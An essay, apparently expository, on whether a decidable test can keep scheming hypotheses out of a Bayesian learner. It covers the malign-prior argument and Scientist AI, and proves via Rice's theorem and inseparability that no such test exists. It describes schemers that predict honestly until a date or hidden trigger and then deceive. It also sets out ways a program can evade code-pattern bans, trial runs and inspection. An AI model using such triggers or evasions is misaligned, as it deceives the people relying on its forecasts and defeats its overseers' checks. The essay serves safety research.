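# Can a computable test keep scheming programs out of an AI's hypothesis class? Undecidability limits and the cost of decidable substitutes

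## What a checkable class of safe hypotheses would have to do

A Bayesian learner gives each candidate explanation of its data a starting weight, shifts weight towards those that predicted the data well, and averages their forecasts by weight. In the most general version, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work of 1964, the learner considers every possible computer program as an explanation. This creates a safety problem, because some programs might contain something that pursues a goal, forecasts accurately for as long as accuracy serves that goal, and then misleads the learner. One possible remedy is to limit the learner to programs that a mechanical test can recognise as safe. Whether such a test can exist is largely a question for computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems programs can solve.

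### A learner that weighs programs

A *hypothesis*, in what follows, is a program that assigns probabilities to the data a learner sees, and the *hypothesis class* is the set of programs to which the learner can give weight. Write w(h) for the starting weight, or prior, of hypothesis h, and h(D) for the probability that h gave to the data D. Bayes' rule then fixes the new weight:

w(h | D) = w(h) · h(D) ÷ (the sum of w(h′) · h′(D) over every h′ in the class)

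The learner's forecast is a *Bayesian mixture*, the average of all the hypotheses' forecasts under these new weights. Solomonoff set the starting weights with a *simplicity prior*, in which each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's weight.

Suppose a weather station reports 1 for a rainy day and 0 for a dry one, and the class contains only two hypotheses. Hypothesis A is 10 bits long and assigns rain a probability of 1/2 every day. Hypothesis B is 13 bits long and assigns it 9/10. Because B is three bits longer, its starting weight is 2³ = 8 times smaller than A's. The starting weights are therefore 8/9 for A and 1/9 for B, and the first forecast of rain is 8/9 × 0.5 + 1/9 × 0.9, or about 54%. Then it rains for five days in a row. A assigned that run a probability of 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.031, and B assigned it 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.590, about 19 times as much. The odds shift from 8 to 1 in favor of A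 to roughly 2.4 to 1 in favor of B. B now holds 70% of the weight, and the forecast of rain for the sixth day is 78%.

If the class contains all programs, the arithmetic is the same, but nobody can carry it out. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) sets out two difficulties. First, program length depends on the language (strictly, on the choice of universal machine, a machine that can run any other machine's program), so there are many simplicity priors and none is neutral. Second, no program can compute such a prior exactly, so real systems must use approximations.

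### How a hypothesis can contain an agent

Bayes' rule ignores how a hypothesis computes its probabilities. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu (2020) considers a learner predicting what a person will type next. One program simulates the person and the room. Another simulates the whole Earth, and another the whole universe from its beginning, with a rule for picking out the right keyboard. A fourth simulates a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours. The simplicity prior penalizes length but not running time, so the vast simulations are not obviously at a disadvantage, because the starting conditions of a universe may take fewer bits to write down than those of one planet.

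These programs all contain agents, because the data come from an agent. That alone does no harm, since an accurate model of a liar predicts the lie correctly. A *benign* hypothesis predicts as well as it can on every input and has no aim that wrong predictions would serve. A *scheming* (or malign) hypothesis predicts well as long as doing so serves some further aim, and predicts falsely when false predictions would serve that aim better.

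Data about people reduce the extra length that a scheming hypothesis might need to describe goals and planning. Abram Demski (2021) argues in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* that if the world being modelled contains goal-driven agents, an accurate hypothesis has to describe goals and planning anyway, so a schemer can use them without adding length. Demski also thinks it possible that a short piece of injected code could turn any hypothesis into a treacherous one. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* (2026) similarly argues that training teaches language models goal-directedness along with prose, because some of the people whose text they learn to continue were expressing goals. LawZero grants that several of the experiments it cites for this used contrived set-ups.

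### The malign-prior argument

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that scheming hypotheses would do more than exist somewhere in the class. They might hold much of the weight. A scene from *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* makes the stakes concrete. A person is going to sit in a sealed room and think for a year. Other people ask the learner, in advance, what that person will say at the end, and they act on the forecast. Following Xu's version, the argument then runs:

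1. Some very short programs simulate worlds with simple laws, and intelligent life evolves in some of those worlds. Xu guesses that about 16 bytes would do in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, and gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range.
2. To count as a hypothesis, the program must also read an output off its world, for instance the state of one cell at regular intervals. The inhabitants can work out which read-out rules are shortest and take control of those places.
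3. If they care about what happens in other worlds, they have a reason to do it, since whoever controls the output controls part of some learner's forecast.
4. Accuracy gains the program weight, so they begin by predicting accurately. They need not do so everywhere. They can concentrate on data streams that feed important decisions, made with a version of the prior that favours their own world.
5. When a decision they care about turns on the forecast, such as the answer from the sealed room, they change the output.

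The concentration in step 4, which the literature calls the anthropic update, accounts for much of the inhabitants' advantage. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable version of the prior, and that one decision in a thousand is important enough. Together, these guesses imply an advantage of 10⁹ to 10¹², equivalent to a program 30 to 40 bits shorter. An honest program doesn't get this advantage, because it has to specify one sensor on one planet out of everything in its universe.

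*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) quotes a comment by the researcher Wei Dai that compares the lengths of the two programs. The honest program's length is the combined length of the physical laws, the starting conditions and a pointer to the right planet. The rival contains the same laws, but different starting conditions and a pointer to the right simulation. The simulators' technology and plans add no length, because they develop from the starting conditions when the program runs. For the same reason, the program's text need not contain an instruction to betray anyone. Xu uses this to answer the objection that "predict N bits, then switch" must be longer than "predict".

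The byte counts are guesses, and nobody has exhibited a program of this kind. The argument also has a long list of premises, most of which *Changing my mind* spells out:

- The simulated world must be simple, and life must evolve there without the programmer writing it in. It must also evolve fairly early, since a pointer to a very late time may be expensive.
- The inhabitants must care a great deal about worlds they can never visit, and have enough computing power to simulate them.
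- They must be able to reason about who uses the prior and for what. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) questions this one: the prior is uncomputable, so agents inside a program can neither run it nor simulate anyone who does, at least if "using the prior" is meant literally.
- Our own world must be computable, and preferably simple.

Applying the argument to AI also requires assuming that the problem carries over from an ideal no machine can run to learners that exist. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) observes that approximations with a reasonable limit on running time could be completely fine, but *Some problems with making induction benign* extends the worry to any convolutional neural network large enough to simulate the Game of Life. *Changing my mind* concludes that the argument is not obviously flawed, but that the prior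 is probably not malign in practice.

Much of the worry remains without the alien civilisations. In a stripped-down version, Demski argues that a rich class contains some malign hypotheses, that a powerful search keeps only hypotheses with very good scores, and that some malign ones score very well, so there is some chance of ending up with one. Demski writes that the most obvious solution is to exclude malign hypotheses from the search space or from the search's results.

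### Scientist AI

This currently matters most for Scientist AI, a proposal from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for an AI trained to estimate probabilities and explain data without pursuing goals. In the version described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a world model proposes theories that would explain the observations, and an inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories. A theory's prior falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to express it. This is the Bayesian mixture again, with neural networks approximating sums that no computer could carry out. The paper proposes to make the family of theories expressive by putting no limit on a theory's length. Citing Christiano, it also warns that some theories might both explain the data and carry hidden directives.

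*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal account. A Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true, and an Explainer proposes unobserved facts that might account for what the Predictor has seen. Before training, a processing step turns most text into records of the form "this author claimed x", so that the system learns that the claim was made without treating x as a fact. The paper considers whether the system might explain its data through a hidden strategic actor. Both papers respond by arguing that such explanations would get little weight, or that training would rarely produce a dangerous Predictor. If anyone could build a test that excluded such explanations altogether, it would be a stronger safeguard.

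### An honest predictor and its double

The simplest case of what the test would have to catch is a pair of programs. Let f be an honest predictor: given a dated history x, it returns its best estimate f(x) of the probability that the next bit is 1. Fix a date T, say 1 January 2030, and let g be the program that computes

g(x) = f(x) if x ends before T, and g(x) = 1 − f(x) otherwise.

From T onwards, g calls likely things unlikely and the reverse. (The two still agree wherever f returns exactly one half.)

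Take any record D that ends before T. The two programs gave the same probability to each bit in it, so f(D) = g(D), and in Bayes' rule the data cancel:

w(f | D) ÷ w(g | D) = w(f) ÷ w(g)

The odds between f and g stay at their prior value, however long the record is. If the date and the flip add 20 bits to g, f starts with about a million times g's weight, and years of flawless data leave that ratio unchanged. Testing the learner on held-back data does not help, because that data also dates from before T. *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* (2021) describes the same difficulty for agents inside a hypothesis, which can deliberately do well on training and validation data and give up accuracy only in deployment.

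Odds of a million to one would be safe enough for a learner that averages over both programs, but they depend on f being in the class and being shorter than g. The malign-prior argument gives a reason to doubt that honest programs always meet those conditions. A learner that searches for a single good program, as most machine learning does, doesn't average over programs and could select g. After T, one confident false forecast would greatly reduce g's weight, but somebody may already have acted on the forecast. Demski argues more generally that rare errors can be catastrophic for planning when an adversary chooses their timing, even if the same number of random errors would hardly matter.

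Running the programs on invented histories with later dates would expose this particular g, but for every finite set of trial inputs there is a variant with a still later date that the trials would miss. The trigger also doesn't have to be a date. Demski mentions a program that turns only once it has reversed the cryptographic hash of a critical password, a condition testers would have little hope of finding by trial. Since no finite amount of testing is enough, one might try to inspect the program's code instead.

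### Text, function and test

Reading the program means working from its text to a conclusion about its behaviour, and computability theory has a small vocabulary for this.

Programs with different *text* can compute the same *function*, as "return x + x" and "return 2 × x" do. Any function that has a program has infinitely many, since one can always add lines that do nothing. A property of a program is *semantic* if it depends only on the function the program computes. "Returns 0 on input 7" is semantic, but "contains a multiplication sign" is not, because it depends on the text. The difference between f and g is semantic, because they return different numbers on some inputs.

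A *total* program halts on every input, for example "return the last bit of x". A *partial* one may run forever on some inputs, for example "if x contains a 1, loop forever; otherwise return 0". Total programs are useful to a learner because a hypothesis that doesn't halt never outputs a forecast.

A set of programs is *decidable* if some program that always halts can determine, from any program's text, whether it belongs to the set. For example, the set of programs shorter than 1,000 characters is decidable. A set is *listable*, or computably enumerable, if some program prints its members one after another, possibly forever. The programs that halt on a blank input are listable, because one can run all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and print the text of each one when it halts. If a program has not yet appeared on this list, waiting longer may never reveal whether it will. A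 *syntactic check* is a decidable test on a program's text, and the hope examined here is that such a check can settle a semantic question.

### Coverage, exclusion, decidability

To remove the danger without making the learner less capable, a class would have to meet three conditions. It would have to contain the benign explanations (*coverage*) and no scheming program (*exclusion*), and a program that always halts would have to be able to determine whether any given text is in the class (*decidability*).

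Any two of these demands are easy to meet together. The empty class is decidable and excludes every schemer, but it contains no programs to make predictions. The class of all programs is decidable and includes g, but it also includes every schemer. The class of exactly the benign programs has perfect coverage and exclusion, but nobody knows how to check membership in it. Rice's theorem (1953) rules out a decidable test for any semantic property that some programs have and others lack. Many programs are neither benign nor scheming, such as one that forecasts badly because of a bug, and the class may include or exclude them. A test could therefore separate the benign programs from the schemers in many different ways, and an impossibility proof has to rule out all of them.

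Coverage can be strong or weak. A class has *strong coverage* if, for every benign function f, it contains every program that honestly computes f, including roundabout programs and programs with lines that do nothing. It has *weak coverage* if it contains at least one such program for each f, even if it excludes nearly all the others.

For the learner's forecasts, the weaker demand is almost as good. Two texts for f make identical predictions, so the second only adds weight to f in the mixture. However, the shortest admitted text may be longer than the shortest text overall. If the shortest text for f is 500 bits long and the shortest admitted one is 520, f starts with about a millionth of the weight it would otherwise have had, and it needs 20 bits of extra evidence to make up the difference. The choice of demand matters much more for the test. Strong coverage requires it to recognise honesty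 however the program is written, while weak coverage lets it accept only programs written in a form that makes honesty easy to check and reject all others without analysing them. Exclusion can't be relaxed in the same way, because a single admitted text for g is enough to put g's forecasts back into the mixture.

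## Proofs that no test separates benign programs from scheming ones

Rice's theorem rules out a test that sorts every program correctly, but a safety test may admit or reject programs that are neither benign nor scheming. A slightly stronger theorem rules out even this easier test. Its proof constructs a program that runs a scheming program g if the test admits it and a benign program f if the test rejects it, so the test misclassifies it either way.

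### Rice's theorem

A property is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others lack it. In *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, Rice (1953) proved that no program can decide any non-trivial semantic property. The paper is about the sets of numbers that programs print, but the result also holds for the functions they compute.

The usual proof starts from the *halting problem*. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program a and every input i, whether a halts on i. If one could, it could be used to write a second program that takes any program's text, loops forever if that program halts when given its own text, and halts otherwise. Given its own text, this second program would halt if and only if it doesn't halt, which is impossible.

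Now suppose that some test decides a non-trivial semantic property P.

1. Take a program that loops forever on every input, and assume that it lacks P. (If it has P, use the property "not P", which the same test decides.)
2. Pick a program b that has P.
3. For any program a and input i, write a new program t: "On input x, run a on i and throw away the result. Then run b on x."
4. If a halts on i, then t computes the same function as b, so it has P. If a doesn't halt on i, then t never reaches its second step. It computes the same function as the program that always loops, so it lacks P.
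5. Applying the test to t therefore reveals whether a halts on i, for any a and i, which is impossible.

Nobody has to run t at any point. Writing down its text is enough, and that always takes a finite time.

Rice concluded that no general method can extract from a program "any information about the set" it prints, but he added that there will be "special methods for particular functions".

Fox (2024) recounts in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that Alfonseca and colleagues applied this kind of argument to AI in 2021. They concluded that nobody can ensure control over intelligent machines in general, because anyone who could would also be able to solve the halting problem. A machine that runs a program a on an input i and then does something harmful will do harm if and only if a halts on i. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment,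 Static and Dynamic* (2026) extends the conclusion to every non-trivial alignment property of an AI that can run arbitrary programs.

### The grey zone

A decidable test can sometimes separate two undecidable sets, provided that programs in neither set may fall on either side. For example, take the programs that halt on a blank input and have an even number of characters, and those that halt on a blank input and have an odd number. Neither set is decidable, but counting characters separates them perfectly. The count also sorts programs that never halt, but these belong to neither set, so it doesn't matter where they go.

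For any two different computable functions f and g, no decidable set of programs contains every program for f and no program for g. The set of programs for f and the set of programs for g are therefore called *inseparable*.

To prove it, suppose a test always halts, admits every program for f and rejects every program for g. Let S be a program that applies the test to S's own text and then does the following with its input x:

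- If the test admits S, run g on x.
- If the test rejects S, run f on x.

If the test admits S, then S computes g, so the test has admitted a program for g. If the test rejects S, then S computes f, so the test has rejected a program for f. Either way, the test fails. The argument doesn't depend on how the test sorts any other program, so it holds even with a grey zone.

Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program like S can produce its own text, and here the construction is short. Let Q be a program with two inputs, a text q and a history x. Q first produces the text of q\*, which is q with its first input fixed as q. It then applies the test to q\*, and runs g on x if the test admits q\* and f on x if the test rejects it. Let S be Q\*, which is Q with its first input fixed as Q's own text. When S runs, it produces the text of Q\*, which is the text of S.

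Felgenhauer (2023), in *Minsky Machines*, gives a computer-checked version of this proof. Its file *Recursive Inseparability* notes that the test doesn't have to be semantic, so it may admit one program for a function and reject another for the same function. The file traces the idea to J. B. Rosser's 1936 work on provable and disprovable sentences of arithmetic. Felgenhauer also constructs a simple inseparable pair from a machine that can only add one to a counter, or subtract one from it and check for zero. The inputs on which this machine stops in state 0 are inseparable from those on which it stops in state 1. On some inputs it does neither, and no way of dividing those inputs between the two sets makes the split decidable.

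### Why the test can't just run the program

Running a program on a history with a later date can expose a known date trigger, but it doesn't work on S. S runs the test, so if the test also runs S, each keeps calling the other. The test then never halts on S, so it isn't decidable.

Adding a time limit doesn't make the test work. Suppose the test stops every trial run after a million steps and then gives a default verdict. S needs more than a million steps to run the test, so the trial run always ends before S returns anything. When S runs without the limit, it computes the default verdict and does the opposite.

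A designer who learns of S can add a line to the test to catch S, but another program will then defeat the amended test. Every test fails on some program, though not all on the same one.

S also contains the whole text of the test, so it is long, and a simplicity prior would give it very little weight. If the test takes up a megabyte, S starts with a weight of less than 2^(-8,000,000). A learner could ignore programs like S if they were the only ones that caused trouble, but the polynomial example below shows that other programs do too.

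*On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) identifies three abilities on which the self-referring proof of Rice's theorem relies: running either of two given programs, using a decision to choose between them, and giving a program access to its own text. The proof doesn't work in a programming language that lacks one of these abilities, which is a reason to look at such languages, but the failure of an impossibility proof doesn't by itself provide a test.

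### Every benign function loses some programs

The theorem holds for any pair of functions, so a designer can't confine the test's errors to a few unusual functions. If the test rejects every program that computes some scheming function g, then for every benign function f, it must also reject at least one program that computes f.

In *A Rice's Theorem for Abstract Semantics*, Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang (2021) study this limit in the tools that programmers use to check code. A tool is *sound* if it never approves a program that lacks the desired property. Their example is a sound tool meant to approve programs that output zero on some input. They show that for every computable function, even the one that returns zero on every input, the tool must reject some program that computes it. They also show that the tool wrongly rejects infinitely many programs. A rejection alone therefore rules out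 no computable function as the one the program computes.

So a decidable class cannot have both strong coverage and exclusion. This argument does not rule out weak coverage, because the test may still admit other programs that compute f.

### What a program can list

Instead of a test that decides whether each program is safe, a designer might settle for a growing list that eventually includes every safe program. Suppose that harm shows in the output, so that a program can recognise a forbidden output when one occurs. Given a trusted predictor f, for example, a forbidden output could be any forecast that differs from f's, assuming that forecasts are exact fractions, which a program can compare.

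Harmful programs are then listable by the method that lists halting programs, modified to run each program on every input and print the program's text at its first forbidden output. Harmless programs are not listable. If they were, one could run both lists together until a given program appeared on one of them. This would decide whether the program is harmful, which is an undecidable semantic property.

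Polynomial equations give a concrete family of programs that needs no self-reference. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) builds its troublesome programs from them, starting with Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method to determine whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. No program can do this for every equation. A schemer h can be built the same way from an equation E and a list of all its candidate solutions in a fixed order. Given a history x that is n days long, h tries the first n candidates. If none of them solves E, it returns f(x), and otherwise it returns 1 − f(x).

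If E has no solution, h computes f and its forecasts are always honest. If the first solution is candidate number 40,000, h gives honest forecasts for about 109 years and flips them from then on. In both cases h halts on every input, and it can be only slightly longer than f. A test that admitted the honest versions of h and rejected the others would determine which equations have solutions. So even a guarantee that every program halts doesn't make such a test possible when the date on which a program would start flipping its forecasts is unknown.

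The same reasoning shows that a formal system that proves nothing false can't prove every harmless program harmless. A program can list all the system's proofs by generating every string of symbols and checking whether each one is a proof. If every harmless program had a proof of its harmlessness, a program could use this method to list all the harmless programs, which no program can do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* similarly concludes from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that an AI can be safe even though a given framework can't prove it.

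### Levels of difficulty

The *arithmetical hierarchy* classifies sets by how far they are from being decidable. A set's level depends on the alternating phrases "there is" and "for every" that its definition needs before a condition that a program can check. Σ₁ sets need a single "there is" and are exactly the listable sets. Π₁ sets need a single "for every", and their complements are listable. Π₂ sets have definitions of the form "for every … there is …".

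| Set of programs | Definition | Level | Members listable? | Non-members listable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | There is an input, and a number of steps, at which the program gives a forbidden output | Σ₁ | Yes | No |
| Harmless | For every input and number of steps, the program gives no forbidden output | Π₁ | No | Yes |
| Programs for f | For every input x there is a number of steps after which the program returns f(x) | Π₂ | No | No |
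| Programs for g | For every input x there is a number of steps after which the program returns g(x) | Π₂ | No | No |

The programs for f are at a higher level than the harmless ones because they also have to halt. A program that loops forever never gives a forbidden output, so it counts as harmless, but it doesn't compute f. Recognising the programs for f is as hard as recognising total programs, because one could find out whether p is total by writing the program "run p on x, throw away the result, return f(x)" and checking whether it computes f. Rice had already proved that no program can list exactly the programs for any one set.

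These levels don't prove that the two sets are inseparable. The programs for f and the programs for g are equally far from being decidable, but so are the halting programs of even length and those of odd length, and counting characters is enough to separate those.

### The Rice–Shapiro theorem

By the Rice–Shapiro theorem, if a program can list exactly the programs that have some semantic property, then for every function with the property, some finite set of its values guarantees that any function sharing them has the property too. Intuitively, the listing program has run for only finitely many steps when it lists a program, so it can have checked only finitely many of that program's outputs. Analyzing the program's code instead of running it does not remove this restriction.

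Rice proved part of this in 1953 and conjectured the rest. His conjecture uses a list of finite "key sets", and a program qualifies once its output includes one of them.

Suppose a listable semantic class contains the honest predictor f. By the theorem, the class then contains every predictor that agrees with a certain finite record of f's forecasts. A predictor that matches f through the last date in that record and flips its forecasts from the next day agrees with the record, so it is also in the class. Any listable semantic class that contains an honest predictor therefore also contains schemers that turn late enough.

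This theorem doesn't apply to a class that admits some programs for f and not others, since such a class isn't semantic, but a variant of the self-reference argument still applies. Let W be a program that, given a history x that is n days long, runs the listing process for n steps. W returns f(x) if its text hasn't appeared on the list by then, and 1 − f(x) if it has. If the list never includes W, then W computes f, and the list lacks an honest program. If the list includes W, then W gives honest forecasts until the day its text appears there and false ones afterwards. (This assumes that f doesn't settle on a forecast of exactly one half, which flipping would leave unchanged.) Strong coverage and exclusion are therefore incompatible even for a class whose admission process may take as long as it needs.

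### Scheming as a motive

The argument so far concerns the functions that programs compute, but the definition of scheming mentions an aim. Two programs could both compute f, one by calculating the forecasts directly and the other by simulating a planner that wants to mislead people. The planner has resolved to mislead them on the day it finds a solution to a certain equation, but the equation has no solution, so the two programs return the same forecasts forever. Only the planner's accuracy serves a further aim. If the second program is scheming and the first is not, then scheming isn't a semantic property, and Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it directly.

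*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* holds that safety depends on what a system does, not on its source code. This is defensible for a learner that only uses forecasts, since the planner with the unsolvable equation never misleads anyone. Fox uses the same distinction to argue against Alfonseca and colleagues. Rice's theorem covers a set of machines only if the set includes every machine that computes the same function as one of its members. Fox argues that the set of intelligent machines probably doesn't meet this condition, because people would have thought less of ChatGPT's intelligence if it had taken a year to answer each question. Fox concludes that nobody has yet proved that it is undecidable whether a machine is intelligent.

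That is a fair objection to using Rice's theorem, but an impossibility proof doesn't need to assume that scheming is semantic. Suppose someone sorts programs into benign, scheming and neither by any standard, including one based on their internal workings. The proof needs only one assumption about the sorting: a program that first runs a computation unrelated to its input, then permanently hands control to a program p, belongs in the same group as p.

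Let f be a benign program and g a scheming one. For any program a, let t(a) be the program that, on input x, first runs a on a's own text, then runs f on x if the result is 0 or g on x if the result is 1. If a returns 0 on its own text, t(a) is f with an irrelevant computation in front, so it is benign. Likewise, if a returns 1, t(a) is scheming. If a does anything else, t(a) may fall into any group.

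Suppose that a test always halts, admits every benign program and rejects every scheming one. Let d be the program that takes a text a, writes out t(a), applies the test to it, and returns 1 if the test admits t(a) and 0 if the test rejects it. If the test admits t(d), then d returns 1 on its own text, so t(d) runs g and is scheming. If the test rejects t(d), then d returns 0, so t(d) runs f and is benign. The test is wrong in both cases, and the argument does not refer to the function that a program computes.

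One can still reject the assumption, for example by adopting a standard with a strict time limit, which a long enough computation before f would exceed. One could also object that t(a) contains g's text even when g never runs, and that no program containing a dormant schemer should be called benign. That is a sensible precaution, but it excludes programs for text they never execute, which amounts to giving up strong coverage.

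### Intensional versions of Rice's theorem

A property is *intensional* if it depends on how a program computes its function. Computer scientists have extended Rice's theorem to many such properties, and Baldan and colleagues summarise and generalise this work. In 2008 Andrea Asperti treated two programs as equivalent only if they compute the same function and their running times (or their use of some other resource) grow at the same rate as inputs get longer. Under this definition, no non-trivial property that equivalent programs always share is decidable. Putting a fixed computation in front of a program adds the same amount of resource use for every input, so it normally doesn't change the growth rate.

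Moyen and Simonsen (2019) relaxed the condition on the set. For any equivalence between programs that meets certain structural requirements, they showed that a set of programs is undecidable if it contains all of one group of equivalent programs and none of another. When programs count as equivalent if they compute the same function, this is the inseparability theorem.

Baldan and colleagues then gave general conditions under which an equivalence qualifies. In one version, it must be possible to fix some of a program's inputs and to combine it with other programs without moving it to another group. There must also be an interpreter that can run any program and stay in that program's group. In one of their examples, merge sort and insertion sort return the same results, but merge sort takes time of order n log n and insertion sort n². No test can recognise all and only the programs that sort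 in time of order n log n, at least on a suitable model of a computer. The conditions fail for some measures, such as the number of different variables a program uses in a run.

Another of their results comes closer to inspecting a program's internal state. They consider flow charts whose only instructions set a variable to zero, copy a variable, add one, or check whether two values are equal. Even for these simple programs, no test can decide whether a given non-trivial relation between variables holds at a chosen point in the program. So no test can decide in general whether a program ever reaches a particular line, even if a programmer has labelled that line as the one where a planner begins to deceive.

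None of these papers discusses motives, and nobody has a formal definition of a scheming motive that their proofs could apply to. If such a motive survives the rewriting these proofs use, then whether a program has it is undecidable, just like whether the program computes a given function.

### Bans on code patterns

It is decidable whether a program's text contains a forbidden pattern, such as a comparison with a date, a call to the system clock or the string "2030". Each ban catches schemers that contain the pattern but misses equivalent programs without it. A program can write 2030 as 2 × 1015, or work out the date from the length of its input. It can also store the whole text of g as one long number and include an interpreter that decodes and runs it, so that the interpreter is the only suspicious part of the text. A designer could ban interpreters, but recognising every program that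 acts as one is again a semantic problem, unless the language is too limited to express one.

The inseparability theorem covers every computable ban, including those not yet devised. Any such ban that catches every program for g also catches some program for f.

Requiring programs to start with reassuring code is no better than banning suspicious code. *Limits of Uniform Certification in the Standard Turing Model* (2026) shows that no opening stretch of code can guarantee a non-trivial semantic property, because a programmer can append a program that lacks the property, and the combination computes what the appended program computes. The argument assumes that control passes to the appended program, so it doesn't cover a wrapper that keeps control and checks each output before releasing it.

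### Designers choose their programs

The standard objection to all these theorems is that nobody has to judge arbitrary programs, because engineers can write their own so that the important properties are easy to prove. Rice concedes this in his remark about special methods. Fox points out that the theorem rules out a method that works for every program but still allows a correct judgment about a particular one. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) accepts that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions, but denies that general guarantees follow.

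The objection is correct, but it needs adjusting for a learner, because the designer of a learner doesn't write the hypotheses. A search finds them, or a prior spreads weight over all of them, and in the malign-prior argument schemers arise without anyone intending them. The designer does choose the language in which hypotheses are written, which determines the class. So the objection helps only if some class is both checkable and rich enough to learn from.

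The theorems rule out a decidable class that contains every program for f and no program for g, but not one that contains only some of the programs for f and none for g. A class whose only member is a single program for f qualifies, but it is useless for learning because constructing it requires already having f. A more useful example is the class of tables that assign a forecast to each possible pattern of rain over the past ten days. Each table has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 entries, and a simple check on a program's text can confirm that it is such a table and nothing more. No table can flip its forecasts in 2030, because its forecasts don't depend on the date.

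The class in this example also leaves out every predictor that takes account of the season, or of anything that happened more than ten days ago. Checking the form of the text rules out a date trigger, but one of a table's 1,024 entries could still be a wrong forecast for a rare pattern.

Every real computer has finite memory, so its behaviour is decidable in principle. A machine with n bits of memory and no further input has at most 2ⁿ states. If it runs for more steps than that, it has repeated a state and will never halt. But a machine with just 1,000 bits can have about 10³⁰¹ states, so the obstacle becomes the time that checking takes. Versions of Rice's theorem for circuits (finite networks of logic gates) concern this obstacle.

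Admitting only programs that always halt is not enough either. Rice showed that questions about the whole set of values a program prints remain undecidable for such programs, even for primitive recursive ones, whose loops all have limits fixed in advance. To exclude schemers, a designer has to restrict the language further or require each program to come with a proof of the relevant property.

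## Restricted programming languages and the price in program length

Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a class with weak coverage, which needs only one program for each benign function. A program that prints suitable programs is enough to build such a class, even without a method for analysing unfamiliar ones.

### From a list to a test

Let F be a set of functions. Suppose that some program, the lister, prints texts p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, that every text on the list computes a function in F, and that every function in F has at least one text on the list. Membership of this list may be undecidable, but a small change to the texts produces a decidable class for the same functions:

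1. At the end of each pᵢ, add a comment containing the number i. Comments don't affect what a program computes.
2. To check an unknown text, look for a number i in a final comment. If there is none, reject the text.
3. Run the lister until it has printed i programs. (If the list is finite, let the lister repeat its last entry forever.)
4. Admit the text if the part before the comment is identical to pᵢ. Otherwise reject it.

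Every step of the check ends, so the class is decidable. The converse also holds, because a program can go through all texts in order of length and print those that a given test admits. So a decidable class for exactly the functions in F exists if and only if some program can list programs for them. The comment giving a program's place i in the list adds about log₂ i bits, or 20 bits for the millionth program, and checking takes as long as the lister takes to reach that program.

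For example, some predictors follow a finite table for all histories up to some length and answer 1/2 on every longer history. By the Rice–Shapiro theorem, no program can list exactly the texts that compute such predictors. But a program can print the tables one after another, which is enough for weak coverage.

Applied to safety, the criterion shifts the difficulty to building a lister that prints an honest program for every benign function and never prints a schemer. One way to build a lister is to choose a programming language in which every program has some useful property, and halting is the obvious one to try first.

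### No list contains every total function

Suppose that every program on the list p₁, p₂, p₃, … is total. Let d be the program that, given a history n days long, runs pₙ on it and returns 0 if pₙ's forecast is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Every program on the list always halts, so d does too. But d's output differs from pₙ's on every history of length n, so no program on the list computes d's function. This is Georg Cantor's diagonal argument, applied to programs.

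So no program can list programs for all total functions without also listing some that fail to halt. By the criterion above, every decidable class of total programs omits some computable function. Adding d to the list doesn't help, because the longer list has a diagonal function of its own. The function d isn't especially complicated either, since a program for it needs little more than the lister and an interpreter to run the listed programs.

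For the same reason, a language in which every program halts can't express its own interpreter, as *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* (2014) notes. If it could, it could express d. Readers of a note by Andrej Bauer (2016) pointed out that this claim depends on coding programs as numbers or syntax trees, a condition that program texts meet. So a schemer in such a language can't hide its code in a number and run it with an interpreter for the whole language, though it can still use a weaker interpreter.

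Losing some computable functions is less serious than it sounds, because every learner that a computer can run has a similar gap. The philosopher Hilary Putnam proved this in 1963, and Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, gives a short version of the proof. For any computable learner, we can construct a sequence in which the next bit is 0 if the learner gives 1 a probability above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. The sequence is computable, yet the learner never gives the true next bit a probability above 1/2, however much of the sequence it has processed. Solomonoff's mixture learns every computable sequence, and it escapes this proof only because no program can compute it exactly. Any learner we can run therefore misses some computable functions, and the remaining question is whether a halting language excludes any that matter.

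### Loop programs

The classic halting language is Loop, which Meyer and Ritchie, in *The complexity of loop programs*, described in 1967. A Loop program works on registers, each of which holds a whole number of any size, and it has five kinds of instruction:

- X = Y copies the number in Y into X.
- X = X + 1 adds one.
- X = 0 sets X to zero.
- LOOP X opens a block of instructions.
- END closes the block.

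The block between LOOP X and END runs as many times as the value of X when the loop begins, even if the block changes X. The program "LOOP X, X = X + 1, END" therefore doubles X and stops, whereas it would run forever if the number of repetitions increased with X. Since the number of repetitions is fixed when each loop starts, every Loop program halts on every input. The syntactic check is trivial because it only has to confirm that each line is one of the five instructions and that the LOOPs and ENDs match like brackets.

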